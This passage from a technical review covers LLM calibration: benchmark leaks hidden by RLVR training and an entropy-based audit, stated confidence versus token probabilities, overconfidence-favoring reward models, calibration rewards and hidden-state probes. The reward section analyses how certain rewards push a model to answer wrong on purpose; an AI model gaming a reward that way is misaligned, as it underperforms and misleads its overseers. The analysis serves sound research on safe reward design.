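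The leak was still visible in the model's answers. Before training, 14.1% of the model's attempts at the leaked problems were correct, compared with 13.2% at the others. After training, the shares were 17.0% and 8.8%. The 95% interval for the gap after training runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. But the result illustrates how a benchmark can leak into RLVR training and distort a model's score without an audit of likelihoods detecting it.

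Reinforcement learning does not always hide a leak in this way. Dai and colleagues also trained models with a reward for reconstructing the reference text, and the probabilities of leaked and other texts then moved apart. Whether a leak stays hidden depends on whether the training signal depends on the text itself. The experiment did not test whether RLVR would erase a trace left by pretraining, which is a common case, because Qwen2 7B showed no sign of having seen the problems beforehand. The nearly equal shift in both groups gives some reason to think such a trace could survive.

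### Auditing a model by asking for a second solution

Tao and colleagues looked for a trace that RLVR does leave. Their method, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to settle on one line of reasoning. The auditor first has the model solve a problem, always taking the most probable token, and records the entropy at every token. The auditor then shows the model its own solution, asks for a different one, and records the entropies again. If the problem was part of the training, the model should find it hard to leave its usual path, and the two sequences $E_1$ and $E_2$ should look alike. The score is

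$$\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

where zeros fill up the shorter sequence before the cosine, and $|E|$ is the length of a sequence. For entropies of (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.95 and the length ratio is 0.75, so the score is 0.71.

The request for a second solution is essential. Low entropy alone did not reliably identify leaked problems, because reinforcement learning also makes a model more certain on problems it has never seen.

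For the test, Tao and colleagues leaked half the problems from two years of the AIME competition into a larger training set. They also generated two sets of logic puzzles, which cannot have appeared in pretraining. The main models were Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-Math 7B. They applied likelihood scores such as perplexity and Min-k% to the models' own responses, because RLVR changes the responses more than it changes the probability of the problem. These scores still did little better than guessing, while Self-Critique improved AUROC by up to 30%.

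Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so an AUROC for one year compares 15 leaked problems with 15 others and has a standard error of about 0.1. The puzzles give firmer evidence because the team could generate as many as it needed. They are also an easier case because a new model has not seen them before, and earlier exposure could confuse the audit.

Tao and colleagues call their setting black-box because the auditor sees only a model's outputs, but calculating the entropy at each token requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. An auditor can approximate the entropy if an API returns the 20 most probable tokens, but can't use the method if it returns only text. The auditor could then still compare accuracy on the suspected benchmark with accuracy on new problems of similar difficulty, although the experiment with Qwen2 suggests that this would take far more than 64 problems of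 each kind.

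## Experiments on asking the model for its confidence

An operator who sees only a model's text can still ask the model for its numerical confidence in an answer. This works through any API and adds only a few tokens, whereas checking whether sampled answers agree takes many full requests. But the model generates the number token by token, so post-training can change it like any other text the model writes.

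### The case for stated confidence in 2023

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models trained on human feedback to state their confidence in their answers. With the simplest prompt, the model gave its best guess and the probability that it was correct. With another, the model gave four guesses and a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable guess. With a third, the model chose a phrase such as "Almost certain" or "Likely", which the researchers converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA.

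Many of the APIs returned no token probabilities, so the team estimated the models' own probabilities by sampling. They asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the confidence. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.078 for the sampled share and 0.024 for the probability the model stated. The table gives the ECE for the sampled share, one stated guess and four stated guesses.

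| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

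With a single guess, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses reduced the error further in every test on SciQ and TruthfulQA, probably because giving alternatives lowered the confidence stated for the first answer. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

The advantage was less consistent for deciding which questions to answer. Tian and colleagues measured accuracy on the most confident share of the answers, averaged over all possible shares. By this measure, a single stated guess scored higher than sampling in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, it scored 0.937, compared with 0.950 for sampling.

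Ten samples are also a rough substitute for a probability. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average, so sampling exaggerates confidence where the model is most in doubt. This bias probably explains little of the result, because doubling the samples for GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't meaningfully improve its calibration. Sampling had another disadvantage for the Claude models, whose default setting discarded the least probable tokens, which makes answers agree more often. The experiment therefore shows that stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement among ten answers, but it did not test stated confidence against probabilities computed from the logits.

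### Reward models that favor confident answers

Preference tuning can reward a language model for stating high confidence in every answer, because the reward models used in tuning can give higher scores to answers that state more confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. They made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its pair.

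It is less clear whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Leng and colleagues write that standard training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, worsened calibration, but it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 9 of their 12 tests of Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K with reasoning, for example, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Both ECE values are close to the model's error rates of 45% and 26%, so its stated confidence was already near 100% before reinforcement learning, and ECE fell because accuracy rose. With Mistral 7B, ECE rose on five of six test sets when the model answered directly, but by less than 0.02 each time.

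The training prompts in the standard PPO runs never asked for a confidence, so the reward model, which prefers high numbers, had none to score. In a separate run, the team added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. After this run, Llama's ECE was higher than before reinforcement learning in 9 of 12 tests. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, AUROC fell from 0.589 to 0.511, which is hardly better than guessing. This run is better evidence than the standard runs that a biased reward model makes stated confidence less reliable.

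One of the team's remedies retrains the reward model to prefer a high number on the better answer and a low number on the worse one. The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence, $\bar r$ a running average of recent scores, and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

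Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the confidence is 0.9 and 1.2 if it is 0.1. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1. The reward is linear in the confidence $s$, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1, and the model has no incentive to give a probability in between. Another problem is that the score measures how much people would like the answer, not whether it is correct.

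On CommonsenseQA, again with direct answers, Llama's ECE was 0.173 after standard PPO and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. AUROC stayed at 0.58. The model's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but the model was no better at giving lower confidence to wrong answers than to correct ones.

### Stated confidence before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that answer probabilities on MMLU were less well calibrated after post-training in their six pairs of models. They also asked the same models about their confidence. Each model rated all four options of a question, one at a time, as a percentage, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and through P(True). The table shows the average ECE over the six models.

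| Method | Base models | Post-trained models, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 |

All three methods were worse calibrated in the chat models, so asking for a confidence did not undo the harm of post-training. In the chat format, P(True) did better than the stated percentage for all six models and better than the phrase for five. An operator with access to token probabilities would have done better using P(True) than asking for a number.

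Only a quarter of the rated options were correct, so a model that is certain every option is correct has an ECE of 0.75. This explains the large errors and may also explain a conflicting result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Instruction tuning raised the average stated confidence in all nine comparisons but lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six.

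Each model in this second test rated only the answer it had chosen, and most of those answers were right. The base models often stated far too little confidence. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the base version of Llama was right 82% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49%. The tuned version was equally accurate and stated 90%, so ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. A general rise in confidence improves calibration when most rated answers are right and worsens it when most are wrong. Neither result shows that tuned models are better at judging individual answers.

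In experiments by Proskurina and colleagues, the models' stated confidence never had a lower ECE than their answer probabilities, before or after tuning. Post-training narrowed the difference in most cases, partly because it worsened the calibration of the answer probabilities in all nine comparisons.

### Whose answer the model is judging

Chat models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, average confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage, 27 when they chose a phrase, and 16 with P(True). For GPT-5.2, the only closed model they tested, the increases were 11, 22 and 8 points. The effect also appeared on school mathematics, common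 misconceptions and open questions.

The four options of a question are mutually exclusive, so their confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from about 135% to 243% when the options were in the user's turn, and from about 198% to 315% when they were in the model's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. It is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would raise confidence in the user's answers. To correct it, they copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence, which requires no access to the weights. On MMLU, this reduced the average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases.

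The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so authorship may not account for the whole difference. Lowering confidence will also reduce the ECE of almost any overconfident model. The researchers report no AUROC, so the remedy may lower the model's stated confidence without helping an operator tell which answers are wrong.

### The same answer after different text

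Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a problem with most comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities. A token's probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer gets one probability after a bare question and another after the prompt that led the model to write it.

Kim and Kang had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU in free text, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for a guess and a probability. To measure the effect, they held each answer, its stated probability and its label as right or wrong fixed, varied only the text before the answer, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities each time.

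| Score for the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

The token probabilities ranked the answers much worse than stated confidence did after the bare question, but better after the original prompt. Their AUROC rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in eight of these, which method did better changed by more than chance could explain. Token probabilities had the lower ECE on average in every context, but which method had the lower ECE also clearly changed in eight of the 20 combinations.

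Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. When the model was prompted for that guess alone, token probabilities already ranked the answers slightly better than stated confidence. A likely reason is that a chat model usually replies to a bare question in a full sentence. If the question is about the capital of France, the probability that the reply starts with "Paris" then depends more on the model's style than on how strongly it favors that answer. This would also explain why the effect was much smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the model was prompted for a single letter. On those questions, the same method had the higher AUROC under every prompt, so multiple-choice tests of token probabilities are less affected by this problem.

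Published comparisons differ in where they read the token probability, and some do not report where they read it. Those that used a bare question may have made stated confidence look better than it was. The 2023 comparison used samples, so it does not have this problem in the same form, but it also changed the prompt and the answer between methods. When Kim and Kang reused its prompt and scored the same answers with both methods, token probabilities did better than stated confidence on average in both ranking and calibration. Their models were mostly small, though they saw the same kind of shift in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They did not test closed models or answers that follow a chain of thought.

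The average token probability also depended on the context. It was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so a threshold fitted with one prompt would not work with the other. Counting only exact matches as correct changed the ECE comparison by 0.181 when the token probability came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the original prompt.

In another test, Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and had the models write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less. Replacing one accepted name for a correct answer with another could change confidence by more than this. On TriviaQA, the models gave the dataset's standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on its list.

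The models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers, even though the prompt did not identify who wrote either. Part of the ownership bias may therefore come from the answer matching what the model would give anyway, and moving the answer into the user's turn would not remove that part.

### Rewards for an honest number

A model that has never had a reason to state accurate confidences can learn to do so, and RLVR makes this convenient because the checker already knows which answers are right. Let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward that Damani and colleagues use, correctness minus the squared error of the confidence, can be given a weight $k$:

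$$R = z - k\,(c - z)^2$$

They use $k=1$, but reporting an honest confidence gives the highest average reward for any positive $k$. The weight $k$ matters because the model could answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. The table shows its average reward for an honest confidence, an inflated confidence, and a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

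| Reward | States 0.3 | States 0.9 | Wrong on purpose, states 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error ($k=1$) | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error ($k=2$) | −0.12 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Squared error alone, with no reward for correctness | −0.21 | −0.57 | 0 |

In every row, honestly reported confidence gets a higher reward than exaggerated confidence, but an honest attempt gets a higher reward than a deliberate error only in the first row. With $k=2$, a deliberate error gets the higher reward on every question that the model has less than a 50% chance of solving, and with the squared error alone, it does so on every question that the model isn't certain to solve.

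Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe in their sense if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for all } c, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The equation comes from setting the derivative of the average reward, $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$, to zero at $c = p$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. The last condition means that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. For the squared error, both fractions equal $-2k$, while $f(0) = 1-k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the reward is safe only when $k \le 1$.

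They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several such rewards. With the squared error alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset. With $k=2$, the damage varied by dataset. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for correctness only. Accuracy fell to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. A flawed reward may therefore ruin the model on one dataset without doing visible harm on another. With $k=1$, accuracy stayed close to that of training for correctness, dropping by up to two percentage points on the harder set of mathematics problems.

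Some safe rewards penalize a model more for stating too much confidence than for stating too little. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models trained with these rewards tended to be less overconfident. A developer can choose among safe rewards based on which error is more dangerous.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ordinary RLVR does not improve a model's stated confidence. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on five sets of mathematics problems and found that the average AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532 during training for correctness. The probability of the whole response had a higher AUROC both before training (0.796) and after (0.749).

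They argue that adding a calibration term to the same reward creates a conflict. Suppose an overconfident model's right answers have somewhat higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right answers more likely and so raises the average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower the average confidence, so it makes high-confidence answers less likely, including many right ones. If $\ell$ is the calibration loss, $\bar c$ the average confidence, $z$ the correctness of an answer and $c$ its confidence, the two gradients have the inner product

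$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, c)$$

For an overconfident model, a higher average confidence increases the loss. The product is therefore negative whenever confidence and correctness increase together, so the gradients point in opposing directions.

The derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although accuracy also rises when right answers become more likely. In the same idealized setting, accuracy grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, and average confidence grows at that rate times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. If right answers average 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, confidence rises only a tenth as fast as accuracy, so training for accuracy narrows the gap between the two. Whether the conflict arises therefore depends on how the calibration term in the combined reward treats accuracy.

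Their method, DCPO, trains correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness updates only the tokens before the marker, and the reward for calibration updates only the confidence. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers among all the samples for that question. If six of eight samples are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 after a right answer and 0.375 after a wrong one.

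DCPO then penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. Tan, Lin and colleagues point out that this is not a proper loss. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones minimizes this penalty by stating the median target, which is 0.875 in the example, although only 75% of the answers are right. With a squared penalty, the model would do best by stating 0.75.

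In the tests by Ma and colleagues, DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 on the mathematics problems. The combined reward with $k=1$ reached 56.5% and 0.139. Training for correctness alone reached an accuracy of 60.4%, about four points higher than the combined reward. Much of that difference may come from asking for a confidence, since the model trained for correctness alone dropped to 57.4% when the prompt also asked for one.

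Later experiments did not find the same loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and accuracy with the combined reward was within one percentage point of accuracy after training for correctness alone. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 8B, as the original experiment had, and accuracy on mathematics was slightly higher with the combined reward. On GPQA, however, Finlay and colleagues' larger model was right only 43% of the time with the combined reward, compared with 60% after training for correctness alone. The smaller model did not have this drop. The team's own method, which also adds calibration to the reward for correctness, reached 58% with the larger model. A combined reward therefore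 need not reduce accuracy, but a developer has to check this on subjects outside the training data as well.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The first statement can reflect only how hard the question is for the model, so its target is the share of correct answers among all samples for that question. The target for the second is whether that sample's answer is correct. If two of eight samples are correct, the first target is 0.25 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the two correct samples and 0 for the rest. Rewards based on the squared error between each stated confidence and its target are added to the reward for correctness.

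Training both from the start failed. The first confidence received nearly the same reward in every sample for a question, so it had little influence on the updates and soon settled on a few values. The team therefore trained only the first confidence for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

To test whether the match between position and target matters, they also trained a version with the two targets swapped. On the three datasets outside the training subject, the matched version had lower ECE at both model sizes. With the larger model on TriviaQA, for example, its ECE was 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the swapped version. But having its own solution in context changed the model's confidence only modestly. On these datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points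 when it was wrong.

### Why stated confidence sticks to a few values

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. For a model that picks confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient of the average reward $J$ with respect to that value's logit is

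$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating the value. If the right number is 0.2 but the model writes it 1% of the time, the update is at most a hundredth of the range of possible rewards. With eight samples per question, the number would appear at all in only about 8% of the groups.

After training with the combined reward, Qwen3 8B still gave few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

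Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The team samples 50 answers to each question and replaces each answer's stated confidence with the average of the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 10 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1. They then select equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, so that the model learns to use the whole range. They train the model on the confidence in all the examples but on the reasoning only in those with right answers, so that it does not learn to imitate mistakes.

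### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The training in these experiments used mathematics problems, so other subjects are a harder test of whether the confidence stays useful. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual ones. The table gives AUROC and ECE.

| Training | Mathematics: AUROC, ECE | Other questions: AUROC, ECE |
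|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.719, 0.344 | 0.657, 0.469 |
| RLVR for correctness only | 0.732, 0.315 | 0.642, 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799, 0.142 | 0.612, 0.255 |
| Combined reward, $k=1$ | 0.824, 0.145 | 0.694, 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then combined reward | 0.863, 0.086 | 0.713, 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.782, 0.122 | 0.681, 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.851, 0.104 | 0.728, 0.173 |

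On the unfamiliar questions, DCPO and the combined reward both had more than twice the ECE they had on mathematics. Adding CalibSFT lowered ECE substantially but improved AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.05. Much of the drop in ECE seems to come from stating lower confidence overall. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had a much lower ECE than the released model but ranked answers to unfamiliar questions worse.

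Finlay and colleagues found a similar pattern. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter model when trained for correctness only, with the combined reward, and with CALIBER.

| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (same subject as the training) | 78% | 0.211, 0.092, 0.028 | 0.502, 0.753, 0.806 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317, 0.161, 0.082 | 0.674, 0.814, 0.809 |
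| GPQA (expert science) | 38% | 0.609, 0.149, 0.093 | 0.503, 0.601, 0.585 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5% | 0.789, 0.546, 0.296 | 0.627, 0.655, 0.669 |

The BigMathDigits results are somewhat inflated because the team used the same questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. On the other three tests, which do not have this problem, CALIBER always had the lowest ECE but ranked answers only about as well as the simpler combined reward did. On GPQA, an AUROC of 0.585 means the stated confidence barely separates right from wrong answers, although an ECE of 0.093 would look respectable by itself.

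The improvement falls short when a model lacks the facts, as on SimpleQA. The 7-billion-parameter model still stated an average confidence of roughly 35% there, but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. The 30-billion-parameter model had an even higher ECE, at 0.399.

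## Experiments on probes that read the model's internal states

A probe uses the numbers a model computes internally, before it produces token probabilities or text, to estimate whether an answer is correct. Even if post-training makes those outputs overconfident, the internal numbers may still help identify correct answers. But a probe is trained on labeled answers, so a fair comparison has to use the same labels to adjust the raw token probabilities.

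### How to build a correctness probe

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The simplest probe takes the vector $h$ from one layer at one token and applies logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, while the language model stays frozen. With a label $y$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it minimizes the average of

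$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If $w\cdot h+b$ is 0.85, the probe outputs 0.70. Its loss is 0.36 if the answer is right and 1.20 if it is wrong. Pretraining uses the same proper loss, which favors calibration, so the probe's output tends to be calibrated on answers like those in its training set. A probe with many weights and few labels can still be overconfident.

Researchers usually choose the layer and token by training a probe at each candidate position and comparing the results on held-out answers. A probe at the last token of a question must predict how well the model will do before it responds, while a probe at the end of the answer can also use the answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies a probe to a vector of 2,560 numbers taken before the model writes any code. On 444 programming tasks, the probe predicted whether the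 first attempt would pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

A probe can also combine many tokens. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tried three ways of doing this. Mean pooling averages the vectors, and attention pooling takes a weighted average with learned weights. Covariance pooling computes

$$\frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

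where the rows of $X$ are the hidden states of $N$ tokens, and the learned matrices $L$ and $R$ reduce each row to 64 numbers. The result captures which features tend to be large at the same tokens.

Probes can also be trained to predict labels other than correctness, such as semantic entropy, which needs no answer key. For long answers, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels each name or other entity as supported or hallucinated. Its probes, trained on about 25,000 samples, score each entity separately, so one invented name is not averaged out in a mostly correct text.

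### What would show that hidden states hold more information

The output layer computes the logits from the last hidden state, so the hidden states contain all the information in the token probabilities, and possibly more. Suppose reward training pushes the top answer to a probability of 0.99 both on questions the model reliably gets right and on questions it often gets wrong. The activations in an earlier layer might still differ between the two kinds of question.

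A probe that has a higher AUROC than a classifier trained on the token probabilities with the same labels suggests that the internal states contain information the probabilities lack. A low ECE is not enough to show this, because almost any score can be recalibrated with labels. The probe should also beat a classifier that reads only the text, since hidden states encode a question's topic and length, which may be enough to identify a hard one.

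Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models contain a good estimate of their accuracy but fail to use it when they state a confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the question. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The weight vectors of the two probes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

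Orthogonal weights are weak evidence that the two signals are separate. If two features of the hidden states rise and fall together, probes that each read one of them can have orthogonal weights but similar outputs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. A version of cosine similarity that accounts for how the hidden states vary explained 98%.

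Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. They added a vector to the hidden states, choosing its strength for each question so that the model would state roughly the probe's estimate. On competition mathematics, this lowered the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. An operator who only needs a confidence score could use the probe's estimate directly.

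### A probe for news forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues tested probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained from Qwen3 8B with a form of RLVR. The questions are about news events, such as which court will hold a hearing, and most of the prompts include retrieved articles. The prompts also state that the model's probability will be graded with a Brier score, which gave the model some incentive to report it honestly.

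The team trained the probes on one forecast per training question and tested them on ten forecasts for each of 302 other questions, or 3,020 in total. Another language model judged which forecasts were right. The team tried all 36 layers, the three kinds of pooling and seven positions in the reasoning. Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. The team chose a covariance probe that reads layer 21 near the end of the reasoning.

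This probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The model was overconfident mainly when its stated confidence was high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. But the two methods ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758.

The probe therefore improved calibration but not ranking. The comparison used raw stated confidence, which Platt scaling or isotonic regression could have adjusted using the probe's training labels. Since the rankings were equally good, this might have removed much of the difference in ECE. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layer using results on the same 302 questions, which would slightly favor the probe. Probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the reasoning added little that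 the probes could use.

The probe had a smaller advantage on questions from two other news sources. On Sky Sports questions its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence, and on Al Jazeera questions it was 0.140, compared with 0.178. The probe's ECE on Al Jazeera questions was three times its ECE on the original test, so an operator would need new labels before relying on a threshold there. Stated confidence also ranked the Al Jazeera forecasts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587.

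Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models, training each probe on 11,835 forecasts.

| Model | ECE: probe, stated confidence | AUROC: probe, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054, 0.287 | 0.768, 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102, 0.255 | 0.783, 0.691 |

The probes also ranked forecasts better here, but some of the reasoning they read already contained a draft answer or a probability. After the team removed these cases, the AUROC gain was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (interval included zero).

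The probes also detected influences that did not appear in the written reasoning. When the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the stated probability changed by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs, but a probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the article's influence, although the change in the stated probability also revealed it.

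### Probes and token probabilities with the same labels

In a mathematics test, Sarfati and colleagues compared probes against token probabilities and against confidence scores recalibrated by isotonic regression. They trained the probes on 3,999 questions from MATH, then tested them on 145 problems from the AIME and AMC competitions, with four attempts at each. The probes read the hidden state just before the final answer. The table compares each probe with the best other score on each measure.

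| Model | AUROC: probe, best other score | ECE: probe, best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B without further training | 0.894, 0.752 | 0.083, 0.270 |
| Qwen3 8B after DCPO | 0.929, 0.865 | 0.143, 0.125 |

After the probe, the token probabilities of the whole response gave the best ranking in both rows. Fitting these scores to labels with isotonic regression cannot reverse their order, so labels alone would not have given them the probe's ranking. This is better evidence than the forecasting test that hidden states contain extra information. Whether the probe was also the best calibrated depended on the model. After DCPO, which trains a model to state accurate confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe.

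The probe still had an advantage in the mathematics test because it could combine thousands of numbers, while isotonic regression adjusted only one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) fits a separate classifier to each kind of signal. It considers 412 responses in which the model had not stated an answer in the first 48 tokens. The classifier that used the average and lowest log probability of those tokens had an AUROC of 0.515, and the one that used hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758.

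A simple classifier using the words of the prompt and the 48 tokens reached 0.641. The hidden states' advantage over this classifier is uncertain, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.206, because only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong. A fine-tuned language model given the text did better than the simple classifier, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every text-only method.

A probe's advantage over a text-based classifier can be even smaller when a model writes long reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Much of the probe's signal was therefore visible in the written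 reasoning.

The probe also missed errors more often when the model could no longer recover from them. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the 8B model from many points in its wrong solutions to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, it could do so until one particular step and almost never afterwards. The probe gave 81% of these solutions at least a 0.5 chance of being right, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have corrected at every point.

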